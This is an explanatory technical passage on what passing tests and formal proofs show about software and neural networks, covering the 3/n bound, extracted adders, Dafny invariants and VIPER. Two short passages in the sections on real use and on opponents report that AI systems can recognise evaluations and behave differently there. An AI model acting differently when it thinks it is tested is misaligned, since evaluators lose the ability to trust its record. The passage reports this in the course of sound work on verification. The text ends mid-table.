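If a program passes every test, a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often it could still fail. This limit is low enough for many everyday uses, but it can almost never show that the program has no faults, and it applies only if the test inputs resemble those in real use.

### The 3/n bound

Suppose that a program fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester runs it on n inputs drawn independently at random. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. By convention, testers rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5% likely. The largest value that remains satisfies

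(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If all n tests pass, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, and with 99% confidence that it is below about 4.6/n. If one of the n tests fails, the 95% limit rises to 4.7/n.

Michaud and colleagues tested their networks on batches of 65,536 inputs. A perfect score on one batch shows with 95% confidence that a network fails on fewer than about 1 input in 22,000. The 95% describes the method, which gives a limit that is too low in at most 5% of uses. It does not mean that this particular network has a 95% chance of being within the limit. That chance also depends on how likely faults were before the test.

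The calculation assumes one test of one candidate, but Michaud's group needed only one of the five networks at each size to get a perfect score. If all five failed on 1 input in 22,000, each would have a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one passed would be 23%. Allowing for the choice among five weakens the limit to about 1 in 14,000, and the search also tried many sizes, which weakens it further. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen network on a fresh batch of inputs and count only that result.

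Random testing is wasteful when the domain is small. If only one of the 1,048,576 pairs of ten-bit numbers gives a wrong sum, the failure rate is about one in a million, and a tester needs about 3.1 million random sums for a 95% chance of finding the error. Testing every pair once takes a third as many sums and is certain to find any error.

### Requirements that testing cannot reach

For some uses, a limit of 1 in 22,000 is far too high. A frequently quoted requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with a working life of 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

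The 3/n bound applies to hours of testing as well as to separate tests. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, you would have to run it for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, start from the individual runs of a control program. If the program runs K times an hour and each run fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in t hours is

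1 − (1 − p)<sup>Kt</sup>

At ten runs a second, a ten-hour flight takes 360,000 runs. Keeping the chance of failure on such a flight to one in a billion requires p to be no more than about 2.8 × 10<sup>−15</sup>. A system that only just meets this requirement fails once in ten billion hours on average. Butler and Finelli calculate how long testers would expect to wait for one failure if they ran several copies at once:

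| Copies running | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

They add that testers can rarely afford to run more than ten copies of such systems, and that one failure is too few for a reliable estimate anyway.

Littlewood and Strigini ask what someone should expect of a program that has already run for t<sub>0</sub> hours without failing. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

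t<sub>0</sub> / (t<sub>0</sub> + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, a program has a 50% chance of running without failure for another 1,000, but only about a 0.1% chance of doing so for another million. To have a 50% chance of a billion more hours without failure, it must already have run for a billion without one. The same starting assumption gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t<sub>0</sub>, so the two approaches agree.

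An observer with good reasons to trust the program can claim more, but the claim then rests mostly on those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the observer wants even odds that the program will run another million hours without failure, after testing it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion, the observer must almost believe it before the test starts.

### Attempts to get more from fewer tests

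Engineers have tried to extrapolate from the faults they have already found. Failures become rarer as they repair a program, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to this trend. Butler and Finelli fitted such curves to six experimental programs. In one, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. They used the curves to estimate how many faults engineers would have to remove to meet the one-in-a-billion requirement. The last of those faults would take an estimated 45,000 to 680,000 years to appear.

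Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the program less. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so the old version's clean record does not fully apply to the repaired one.

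Separate teams can also write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody. Price and colleagues found the same problem in neural adders with long carries. Agreement among programs extracted from several networks is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if their failures were independent.

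The extraction method's track record does not help much either. According to Littlewood and Strigini, if a method has produced n good programs in n attempts, an observer with no earlier opinion should give the next program a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of being good. After ten successes in ten attempts, that probability is 11/12, which leaves a chance of about 8% that the next program is bad.

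Speed helps more, because a distilled algorithm can process test inputs as fast as the computer allows, while an aircraft's control program needs a new reading for every run. At a billion sums a second, a tester can show in three seconds that an adder fails on fewer than one random pair in a billion. Butler and Finelli found that even their aircraft-level requirement becomes testable if a system rarely receives inputs and each test is quick. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the expected testing time falls to 16 days.

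In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made much longer tests possible, but add that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the testing software and the "oracle", which decides whether each answer is right, are trustworthy. If there is one chance in a thousand that the oracle accepts wrong answers, a billion passes do not remove that doubt. They also explain that the limit on what testing can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence people have the resources to collect, correcting readers who credit them with a fixed limit such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses.

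### Tests must resemble real use

All these calculations assume that the test inputs follow the same distribution as the inputs the program will receive in use. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another, and that nobody knows how to convert a failure rate measured in one setting into a rate for another.

Uniformly random test numbers can be a poor match for the numbers an algorithm is given in use. Suppose that a 64-bit adder fails whenever either number is below a million. Almost all 64-bit numbers are far larger than that, so the adder has a 99.99% chance of passing a billion random tests. A shop that used it to add up prices in pence would get a wrong answer almost every time. The 3/n bound would still be correct for random 64-bit numbers, but it would not apply to the shop's prices.

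Real use is harder to imitate for AI agents, which carry out long tasks in varied surroundings. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with those they made in similar situations in real use. All six had lower success rates in the evaluations. A tester would therefore have underestimated how well these models behaved in practice, though a mismatch could also hide failures.

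### A fault that random tests almost never find

Suppose an adder for n-bit numbers is wrong whenever a carry starts at the lowest bit and passes through every higher bit, and right otherwise. This fault is an extreme case of a carry rule that works only up to a certain distance.

For the carry to start, both lowest bits must be 1, which has probability 1/4. Each of the n − 1 higher positions passes the carry on if it contains one 1 and one 0, which has probability 1/2. The adder therefore fails on a random pair with probability

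1/4 × (1/2)<sup>n−1</sup> = 2<sup>−(n+1)</sup>

The table shows how quickly the fault disappears from view as the numbers get longer:

| Bits | Pairs that fail | Expected failures in 65,536 random tests | Average wait for a failure at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 2,048 | 32 | 2 microseconds |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.03 | 2 milliseconds |
| 32 | 1 in 8.6 billion | 0.000008 | 9 seconds |
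| 48 | 1 in 560 trillion | About 10<sup>−10</sup> | 6.5 days |
| 64 | 1 in 37 billion billion | About 2 × 10<sup>−15</sup> | 1,200 years |

One test batch of the size that Michaud's group used has about a 1 in 80 trillion chance of missing the fault at ten bits, but a 97% chance of missing it at 20 bits.

At 64 bits, even a year of testing at a billion sums a second would probably find no errors. The 3/n bound on the failure rate would then be about 1 in 10 million billion. That bound is correct, yet the adder gives the wrong answer for 2<sup>63</sup> pairs of inputs, or about 9 billion billion.

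The fault matters because some of the failing pairs are ordinary. If programs added only random pairs, a person would be unlikely to see a failure in a lifetime. However, computers normally store −1 as a row of ones, so adding 1 to it starts a carry at the lowest bit that passes through all the others. A program that counted down by adding −1 would hit the fault whenever it went from 1 to 0.

A tester who thinks of long carries can find the fault with that one sum. The tester can also keep the tests random but change their distribution to find faults that ordinary inputs would reveal too rarely. For instance, every carry can start at the lowest bit and be equally likely to pass through any number of higher positions from 0 to 63. A batch of 65,536 tests then includes the full-length carry about 1,000 times. The 3/n bound for this batch applies to the new distribution, so it does not directly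 give the failure rate in ordinary use.

### How often clean records hid a fault

Finding out how often a clean test record misleads requires systems that researchers have both tested and tried to prove correct. Hara and Watanabe did both with Neural NP4G, which trains small networks to learn logical rules. Some of its tasks concern family trees, such as deciding whether a person has a father. Others concern graphs, which are sets of points, called vertices, joined by one-way connections, called edges. Some of the vertices are red. One graph task is to decide whether a vertex has exactly one outgoing edge.

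The researchers trained networks ten times on each of 14 tasks, using different random starting weights each time. They trained the networks on family trees and graphs with 10 to 40 members and tested them on ones with up to 500. For every run, they also tried to prove that the network follows the intended rule on family trees or graphs of any finite size.

A proof began by calculating a range for every number inside the network, covering all possible inputs. In one attempt at the father task, the final number was always about −8.4 for a person with no father in the tree and about 15.4 for a person with one. The network answers "yes" if this number is not negative, so it must be right about everyone. In general, this procedure produces a logical formula that matches the network, and a second program checks whether the formula is equivalent to the intended rule. The check can end in a proof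 or a counterexample, or it can fail to decide. The table compares its results with the networks' performance on the validation and test data, none of which the researchers had used for training:

| Errors on validation and test data | Proved correct | Counterexample found | Undecided | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 0 | 12 | 108 |
| At least one | 0 | 18 | 14 | 32 |

A clean record was a good sign, since 96 of the 108 networks with one were provably correct. Hara and Watanabe then looked more closely at three of the 12 undecided cases. One network was correct, but its formula contained a redundant condition that the checker had not simplified. The other two were wrong.

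One of the wrong networks had to recognise vertices with exactly one outgoing edge, and the other had to recognise those with exactly two. Both had learned an extra condition, that the graph must contain at least one vertex that is not red. A counterexample for the first network is a graph of ten red vertices with a single edge from one vertex to another. The right answer for the vertex at the start of the edge is "yes", but the network output "no".

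Each of these networks had made 37,200 correct predictions on the validation and test data. The tests missed the fault because the researchers' graph generator made each vertex red with probability 1/4. A ten-vertex graph is then entirely red about once in a million, and larger ones far more rarely. The validation and test data for each attempt included 256 ten-vertex graphs, so the chance that any was all red was about 1 in 4,000. If the generator had made vertices red 90% of the time, about a third of the ten-vertex graphs would have been all red, and the fault would probably have shown up at once. Reading the extracted formula was much more effective, because colour has nothing to do with counting edges and is easy to spot as an error in the formula.

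The other nine networks, all from family-tree tasks, remain undecided, so between 2 and 11 of the 108 clean records belong to networks that learned a wrong rule.

The study also shows why the number of predictions can't always be used as n in the 3/n bound. In tasks about pairs of vertices or people, each network made about 2.5 million test predictions, which would give a limit of 1 error in 830,000 if they were independent. But predictions about the same graph or family tree are not independent, and these came from only 628 graphs or trees, with 40% from the four largest. Counting each graph or tree as one test gives a much weaker limit of errors in about 1 in 210 graphs or trees.

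Larger inputs were sometimes easier. On the task of deciding whether one vertex can reach another in at most six steps, average accuracy rose from 81% on ten-vertex graphs to 100% on 500-vertex graphs. Every pair in the large graphs was within six steps, so a program that always answered "yes" would also have scored 100%. Eight of the ten networks had learned a wrong rule. Before relying on a high score, it is worth checking how well a constant answer would do.

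### Comparing exact checks, partial properties and tests

In a smaller experiment, Hara and Watanabe compared different ways of deciding when a network has learned its task. One task was to reverse the edges of a graph, so that the answer for x and y is "yes" if an edge runs from y to x. The other was to ignore direction and answer "yes" if there is an edge either way. The networks initially trained on a single random graph with three vertices, which is too little to determine the rule. A "detector" checked the network after every 200 training steps, up to 600, and training stopped if the detector accepted the network.

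They compared three kinds of detector:

- **Exact.** This checked whether the network followed the intended rule on every graph. There were two versions, one of which hid the rule's formula from the learner, and their results were identical.
- **Partial.** This checked on every graph that adding edges never changed a "yes" to a "no". For the second task, it also checked that swapping x and y left the answer unchanged.
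- **Finite tests.** This compared the network's answers with the right ones on eight random graphs, each with four vertices.

In half the runs, the researchers added the counterexamples that a detector found to the training data. There were ten runs for each combination, and an exact check afterwards showed which of the accepted networks were wrong:

| Detector | Reversal, no feedback | Reversal, with feedback | Either direction, no feedback | Either direction, with feedback |
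|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 5 accepted, 0 wrong | 8 accepted, 0 wrong | 2 accepted, 0 wrong | 5 accepted, 0 wrong |
| Partial | 8 accepted, 3 wrong | 10 accepted, 4 wrong | 8 accepted, 6 wrong | 10 accepted, 8 wrong |
| Finite tests | 6 accepted, 1 wrong | 10 accepted, 2 wrong | 2 accepted, 0 wrong | 7 accepted, 0 wrong |

The partial detector accepted 21 wrong rules in all, compared with 3 for the finite tests, which checked for the right answers on eight graphs. The detector's proof covered every possible graph, but the properties it proved were too weak. A network that always answers "yes" satisfies them, as does one that always answers "no".

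The tests missed some errors even though the domain was simple. The networks in this experiment could use only four facts about a pair of vertices: whether there is an edge in each direction, and whether each vertex is red. That makes 16 cases, all of which an exact check can cover. The eight graphs contained 96 ordered pairs, but a wrong rule passed, so at least one of the 16 cases must have been missing from them. A tester who had listed the cases first could have covered them all with fewer pairs.

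With feedback, the finite tests led to seven correct networks on the second task, and the exact detector led to five. The two detectors returned different counterexamples, and some counterexamples are more useful for training than others. An exact check guarantees that an accepted network is correct, but training may still fail to find one.

The error rates in these experiments may not apply to other systems. The researchers knew the intended rule for every task, and they chose the operations that the networks could use. In the main experiment, later tasks reused parts learned in earlier ones, so the 140 attempts were not fully independent. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. The detector experiment used only two simple tasks and very small networks, with ten runs per combination, so differences of one or two networks may be due to chance.

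### Opponents and systems that recognise tests

If an opponent chooses the inputs, the failure rate on random inputs hardly matters, because anyone who discovers that the 64-bit adder gets −1 + 1 wrong can submit that sum every time.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if the system can recognise a test and behave differently. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that this is a practical concern for the most capable AI models. More tests of the same kind do not help, because the system can recognise those too.

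## Proving the extracted program correct for every input

Passing every test doesn't show that a program is correct on untested inputs. For a short extracted program, we can often determine whether it is correct on every input. If the domain is small, a computer can run the program on every input. If the program has a suitable structure, testing a limited set of inputs can be enough to establish whether it is correct on all the others. Otherwise, someone has to prove a statement about the program's text. For a program with a loop, that usually means finding an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass.

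### Running every input

The test function `check` compares the adder's answer with Python's own addition. Three lines run it on every pair of ten-bit numbers:

```python
for a in range(1024):
    for b in range(1024):
        check(a, b, 10)
```

If this check finishes without an error, the published adder is correct on all 1,048,576 pairs, with sums that wrap around at 1,024. The check is then a complete proof by cases, and it takes a few seconds. It needs no invariant or translation into another language. It works just as well on a program that nobody can read, and it also works on the network itself.

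The program must give the same output whenever it receives the same input. If it uses random numbers, the time of day or data left over from earlier calls, testing every pair of numbers once does not cover every situation.

The number of pairs quadruples with each extra bit, so exhaustive runs soon become impractical:

| Bits per number | Pairs | Time at a billion sums a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
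| 16 | 4.3 billion | 4 seconds |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 24 | 280 trillion | 3 days |
| 32 | 18 billion billion | 585 years |

For inputs of up to about 20 bits, there is little reason to do anything more complicated than run the program on every input. This is also feasible for a function of a single 32-bit number, which has only 4.3 billion possible inputs. But no computer can test every input if inputs can be any length.

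### Finite checks that settle infinitely many inputs

Sometimes testing a program on a few inputs is enough to prove it correct on all of them. The best-known example concerns sorting networks, which are unrelated to neural networks. A sorting network is a fixed list of instructions such as "compare the items in positions 2 and 5, and swap them if they are in the wrong order". The positions never depend on the items. The zero-one principle is the theorem that if a sorting network correctly sorts every list of 0s and 1s of a given length, it correctly sorts every list of that length.

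To prove this, suppose the network fails on some list by putting a 7 before a 4. In the original list, replace every item that is at least 7 with a 1 and every smaller item with a 0, then run the network again. The replacement never reverses the order of two items, so the 0s and 1s can follow the same paths through the network as the items they replaced. The new output has a 1 where the 7 was and a 0 where the 4 was, so the network also fails on a list of 0s and 1s.

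This reduces the number of cases to check from 3,628,800 orderings to 1,024 lists for 10 items, and from about 21 trillion orderings to 65,536 lists for 16 items.

The theorem applies only to programs that do nothing except compare and swap at fixed positions, and someone must first establish this, usually by reading the code. A program that counts the 0s in its input, then outputs that many 0s followed by 1s, would pass all 1,024 checks but fail to sort any other numbers. The neural sorters from Li's group choose their next step according to earlier comparisons, so the theorem does not cover them.

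A similar result covers extracted automata on strings of every length. If two deterministic automata with m and n states give the same answer on every string of up to m + n − 2 symbols, they give the same answer on all strings. Longer strings cannot reveal a difference that all the shorter ones miss, because an automaton stores only its current state. The ideal automaton for checking wrap-around addition has three states. If the extracted automaton also had three, it would be enough to compare the two on every string of up to four columns. Each column contains three bits, so there are eight possible columns and 4,681 strings to check.

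### Recursion as a way to make the check finite

Cai, Shin and Song (2017), in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, designed a neural system so that a finite check could establish how it behaves on every input. They started from the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a network that performs a task by calling small named subprograms. At each step the network reads a few cells of an external scratch pad, then either calls another subprogram or returns. For decimal addition, one subprogram adds the current column and writes the digit and any carry, and another moves to the next column. The network learns from complete records of these calls, which show every step of the method as well as the answer.

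In the original design, a single call to the addition program loops over all the columns, and the network's hidden state carries over from one column to the next. A sum with 5,000 digits could therefore produce a hidden state that no shorter sum produces. Cai, Shin and Song changed the training records so that the addition program handles one column and then calls itself to do the rest. The interpreter resets the hidden state to zero at the start of every call. Each call then takes a fixed number of steps, and a longer sum leads to more calls but no new situations.

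They could then prove correctness by establishing the following:

for every i in V, M(i) = P(i)

Here i is a sequence of observations the network makes within one call, and V is the set of all such sequences that valid problems can produce. M(i) is the network's next step, and P(i) is the next step of a correct reference program. If the two match for every i in V, the network follows the reference program from start to finish on every valid problem. Since V is finite, one can check this by running the network on each sequence in V.

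The difficult part is getting V right. If it omits a sequence that can really occur, the proof has a gap. If it includes impossible sequences, the reference program may have no defined next step for them. The researchers began with everything the network could observe at the start of a problem, then used the reference program to work out what it could observe after each step. Next, they looked for a set of problems that together produce every sequence in V, and compared the network's steps on those problems with the reference program's:

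| Task | Training records | Problems in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 200, with up to three digits | 20,181 sums |
| Bubble sort | 3, from lists of six or seven items | One list of ten items |
| Quicksort | 4, from lists of five items | One list of ten items |
| Topological sort | 6, from graphs of five or seven points | 73 graphs |

Bubble sort and quicksort both put a list in order. Topological sorting arranges tasks so that each comes after the ones it depends on. The networks passed every check. The addition network's check contained about a hundred times as many sums as its training data, so the network had learned to handle sums it had not seen.

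One list can be enough for the sorting tasks because those networks receive only the results of comparisons and a few facts such as whether a pointer has reached the end, and a well-chosen list produces every relevant sequence of these inputs. The researchers had to redesign the systems to achieve this. Their first bubble sort network received the numbers themselves, which made V much larger. An earlier version of quicksort generalised just as well in practice, but they replaced it because its extra functions made V hard to work out. The need for a proof is therefore best considered when the system is being designed.

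When trained on the full training set for addition, the looping and recursive versions both got every tested sum right, at lengths of up to 5,000 digits. When the researchers trained both on only five one-digit sums, the recursive version could add long numbers whose columns all came from those five sums, but the looping version failed. In quicksort tests on random lists, both versions were perfect at up to seven items. The looping version sorted only 73% of 11-item lists and no 70-item lists, while the recursive version sorted all of them.

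The addition proof assumes that both numbers have the same number of digits and no leading zeros, although Cai and colleagues say these assumptions would be easy to remove. They worked out V by careful reasoning and suggest that future work might automate this. The method also needs a correct reference program that specifies every step, so it can show that a network has learned a known algorithm but cannot certify a newly discovered one. If the inputs were images of handwritten digits, V could be far too large to check.

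### Proving addition correct at every length

An invariant lets us prove the extracted adder correct for numbers of any length, but first we must change its loop to run once for each bit of the input instead of ten times.

Number the passes from 0. On pass i, let s<sub>i</sub> and t<sub>i</sub> be the two input bits, c<sub>i</sub> the carry coming in, and y<sub>i</sub> the output bit. Let S<sub>i</sub>, T<sub>i</sub> and Y<sub>i</sub> be the values of the first i bits of the two inputs and the output. The invariant is that after i passes,

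Y<sub>i</sub> + 2<sup>i</sup>c<sub>i</sub> = S<sub>i</sub> + T<sub>i</sub>

The output so far, plus the carry multiplied by its place value, equals the sum of the inputs read so far. For example, after two passes on 3 + 7, the output bits are 0 and 1, which are worth 2, and the carry of 1 is worth 4. The program has read two 1s from each number, which together are worth 3 per number, so both sides equal 6.

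Before the loop starts, every term is zero, so the invariant holds. It remains to show that each pass preserves it. A single pass uses only three bits, the incoming carry c and the input bits s and t, so there are eight cases. In each one, the program's output bit y and new carry c′ must satisfy

y + 2c′ = c + s + t

| c | s | t | c + s + t | y | c′ | y + 2c′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
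| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Now suppose that the invariant holds after i passes. The next output bit is worth 2<sup>i</sup>y<sub>i</sub>, and the new carry is worth 2<sup>i+1</sup>c<sub>i+1</sub>. So after one more pass:

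Y<sub>i+1</sub> + 2<sup>i+1</sup>c<sub>i+1</sub>

= Y<sub>i</sub> + 2<sup>i</sup>(y<sub>i</sub> + 2c<sub>i+1</sub>)

= Y<sub>i</sub> + 2<sup>i</sup>(c<sub>i</sub> + s<sub>i</sub> + t<sub>i</sub>)

= S<sub>i</sub> + T<sub>i</sub> + 2<sup>i</sup>s<sub>i</sub> + 2<sup>i</sup>t<sub>i</sub>

= S<sub>i+1</sub> + T<sub>i+1</sub>

The third line uses the table, and the fourth uses the invariant from the previous pass. The invariant holds at the start and every pass preserves it, so by induction it holds after any number of passes.

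For n-bit numbers, the loop ends after n passes with Y<sub>n</sub> + 2<sup>n</sup>c<sub>n</sub> equal to the full sum. The output Y<sub>n</sub> is below 2<sup>n</sup>, so it is the remainder when the sum is divided by 2<sup>n</sup>, which is what wrap-around addition requires. If the program also appended the last carry, its answer would be the exact sum. In both versions, eight cases and a few lines of algebra prove the result for numbers of any length.

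A wrong program would fail at a specific point in the proof. If the carry rule were `> 0` instead of `> 1`, the second row of the table would have y = 1 and c′ = 1, so y + 2c′ would be 3 instead of 1. The ten-position rule would fail because its carry depends on bits from earlier positions, and for some values of those bits it differs from the carry the table requires.

Finding the invariant takes some thought, because it must contain enough information to prove that it will still hold after the next pass, and a true statement may be too weak for that. For example, after every pass the output so far equals the sum so far, modulo 2<sup>i</sup>. But this doesn't specify the carry, so we can't use it to work out what the next pass will do.

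In Dafny, using the `Value` and `IsBits` functions from the specification, the invariant could look like this:

```dafny
while i < |s|
  invariant 0 <= i <= |s| && |answer| == i && IsBits(answer)
  invariant carry == 0 || carry == 1
  invariant Value(answer) + carry * Pow2(i)
         == Value(s[..i]) + Value(t[..i])
```

Here `s[..i]` is the first i bits of `s`, and `Pow2(i)` returns 2<sup>i</sup>. Dafny checks that the invariants hold at the start and that each pass preserves them. It would probably also need a short separate proof that appending a bit to the high end of an i-bit list increases its value by that bit times 2<sup>i</sup>, because `Value` works from the low end.

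### Reading the published Dafny proof

Michaud and colleagues proved the adder correct in a different way. They converted the Python program to Dafny by hand and added conditions for Dafny to check. The precondition is

```dafny
requires s.Length == 10 && t.Length == 10
```

The inputs are arrays of true and false values, so this allows every pair of ten-bit numbers and nothing else. The line that states correctness is

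```dafny
ensures BitAddition(s, t) == sresult
```

`sresult` is the program's output. `BitAddition` converts both arrays to Dafny's built-in type for ten-bit numbers, adds them with `+`, which wraps around on overflow, and converts the sum back to a list of bits. The theorem is therefore that the translated program always gives the same ten bits as Dafny's ten-bit addition. A reader also has to check the conversion functions, since a mistake in them would change what the theorem means.

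The main loop has three invariants. The first keeps the position `i` within the array. The second gives a formula for the carry, which is false at the start of the loop and is then computed from the previous position's input and output bits. Two input bits of 1 always produce a carry, and two of 0 never do. If the input bits differ, a carry goes out only if one came in, which can be determined from the output bit because it is 0 with an incoming carry and 1 without one. The third invariant requires each output bit so far to be the exclusive or of its two input bits and the carry given by this formula.

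These invariants connect each position only to the one before it and don't refer to the value of a number, so Dafny still has to prove that ten output bits connected in this way equal the built-in sum. It can do this automatically because ten-bit addition is a fixed logical formula with 20 input bits. Addition of unlimited length has no such formula, so if the length were variable, the loop invariants would still hold, but the final step would need an argument by induction like the one above.

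The theorem therefore covers much less than Tegmark's phrase "any numbers whatsoever" suggests, though the paper's appendix correctly describes it as a result about ten-bit addition. The published program can't be proved correct for longer numbers, because its loop always stops after ten passes.

Even within ten bits, the theorem may cover few or no pairs that were missing from the training data. If the 41 million or more training examples were all fresh random pairs, the chance that at least one possible pair never appeared is about 1 in 90 billion. The paper does not specify whether the examples were fresh. It mentions a training dataset, which suggests that the researchers may have reused a stored set of examples, but it does not give the set's size. A stored set of a million random pairs would contain about 62% of the possible pairs, and a set of 100,000 about 9%.

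If the training examples were fresh, the theorem almost certainly adds nothing about unseen inputs. It would still show that the program is right on every ten-bit pair, which a low training loss does not, and that the extraction introduced no error. If the stored set was small, the theorem would cover many unseen pairs. In both cases, the three-line exhaustive run would show the same thing in a few seconds, and for the original Python instead of a translation. The published proof is more useful as a demonstration of how to verify an extracted program. The proof for numbers of any length provides the evidence that the distilled algorithm works far beyond its training data.

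### VIPER: a proof about a controller

An early example from control is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018). It turns a neural policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is the ball's speed below 2?" that ends in an action. The extraction works as follows:

1. Developers train a neural policy that also estimates the long-term value of each possible action.
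2. The policy plays the game, and VIPER records each state along with the action that the policy chose. It fits a decision tree to these examples.
3. The tree plays the game. Its mistakes lead to states that the neural policy would rarely reach, so VIPER records what the neural policy would do in those states and adds them to the examples.
4. VIPER fits a new tree, repeats the process, and finally keeps the tree that performs best.

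When VIPER fits a tree, it gives more weight to states where the choice of action matters. Suppose the best action has a value of 0.90 and the worst 0.88 while the ball is moving away from the paddle, but 0.90 and −1 just before the ball arrives. VIPER would give the later state 95 times as much weight, because the difference between the best and worst actions is 1.90 instead of 0.02. A small tree can then use most of its questions on decisions that affect the result.

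A decision tree is easier to verify than a network because each path through it is a short list of simple inequalities. A solver can combine these with equations for how the game changes at each step. Bastani and colleagues proved different properties of trees for three games, and each tree performed as well as the network it came from.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" proves that a decision tree never loses in a simplified version of the video game Pong. The proof uses something similar to a loop invariant. From any state in a chosen set, the game always returns to that set before the ball can get past the paddle. Verification first found a counterexample in which the paddle missed, and a modified version then passed. For a cart that must balance a pole, the paper proves stability, meaning that a pole that starts close to upright moves back towards upright. For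 a version of Atari Pong, it proves only robustness, meaning that sufficiently small changes to the numbers describing the game do not change the tree's action. Robustness does not show that the tree plays well, since a tree that always moved the paddle up would also be robust.

Other researchers have since extended this approach. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extracts trees for games with several agents. Inala's group used state machines, which have the memory that an ordinary decision tree lacks. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that tracks sets of possible states without gaps in time. A proof that covers a car's position only every tenth of a second could miss a collision between those moments.

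The same paper proves that no algorithm can decide safety for all systems controlled by decision trees, even when their equations of motion are very simple. Extracting a readable program therefore does not guarantee that anyone can prove it safe, because the difficulty can come from how the program interacts with its surroundings.

### Proved, wrong or undecided

An attempt at verification can end with a proof, a counterexample or no answer. Each result calls for different next steps.

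After proving the program correct, the user should make sure that it receives only inputs that meet the precondition. The published adder does not check the length of its inputs, so it needs an extra line that rejects lists of the wrong length. The user should also search the proof for statements that the verifier assumed without checking, such as anything after the word `assume` in Dafny. Anyone who edits the program needs to run the verification again, because the old proof does not apply to the new code.

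When the verifier reports a counterexample, the user should run the program on it, because some counterexamples are false alarms. For example, if the adder is verified using only the weak invariant about the output modulo 2<sup>i</sup>, the verifier may report a counterexample in which the inputs are 0 and 0 but the carry is 1 after the first pass. That carry can never occur, and the program correctly returns zero. The invariant is too weak to rule it out, so the user needs a stronger one.

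If the program does give the wrong answer, the next step is to run the network on the same input. If the network is right, the extraction introduced the error. If the network is also wrong, it probably learned the wrong rule, and one can repair the program by hand or retrain the network with more examples of that kind. The answer may also be acceptable and the specification wrong, as when someone checks a wrap-around adder against exact sums.

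If the verifier runs out of time or cannot prove a condition, the program may be right or wrong. Hara and Watanabe closely examined three undecided networks that had made no errors in testing, and found that one was correct and two were wrong. A good first response is to run the program on every input up to some small size, because many wrong rules fail on these inputs. If no error appears, the user can help the verifier by strengthening the invariant or adding intermediate steps. Michaud's group added intermediate steps by stating inside the loop what the carry should be before and after each update.

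Another option is to prove a weaker claim. A solver may be able to verify an adder for 64-bit numbers even if nobody has found a proof for every length, and that is enough if the program will only receive 64-bit numbers. One can also simplify the program, as Cai, Shin and Song did with quicksort. If none of this works, any claim about the program's reliability has to rest on the tests.

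## Proving properties of the network when no program can be extracted

MIPS failed on 30 of its 62 tasks, and a network that recognises pedestrians may contain no short program to extract. A trained network is still a mathematical function with known weights, so one can try to prove statements about the network itself. Most of these statements have the form

for every input x in a region X, the output f(x) has property P

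*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that verifiers in practice search for a counterexample, an input in X whose output lacks P. If a verifier shows that none exists, it has proved that every input in X produces an output with P. How much we can conclude about generalisation from that proof depends on how large X is and how strict P is.

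### Bounds and case splits on a tiny network

Many networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Here is a network with two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose we want to prove that y is at most 1 for every x from 0 to 2. Testing every value is impossible, because there are infinitely many. The simplest alternative is to work out a range for each quantity in turn:

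| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 |
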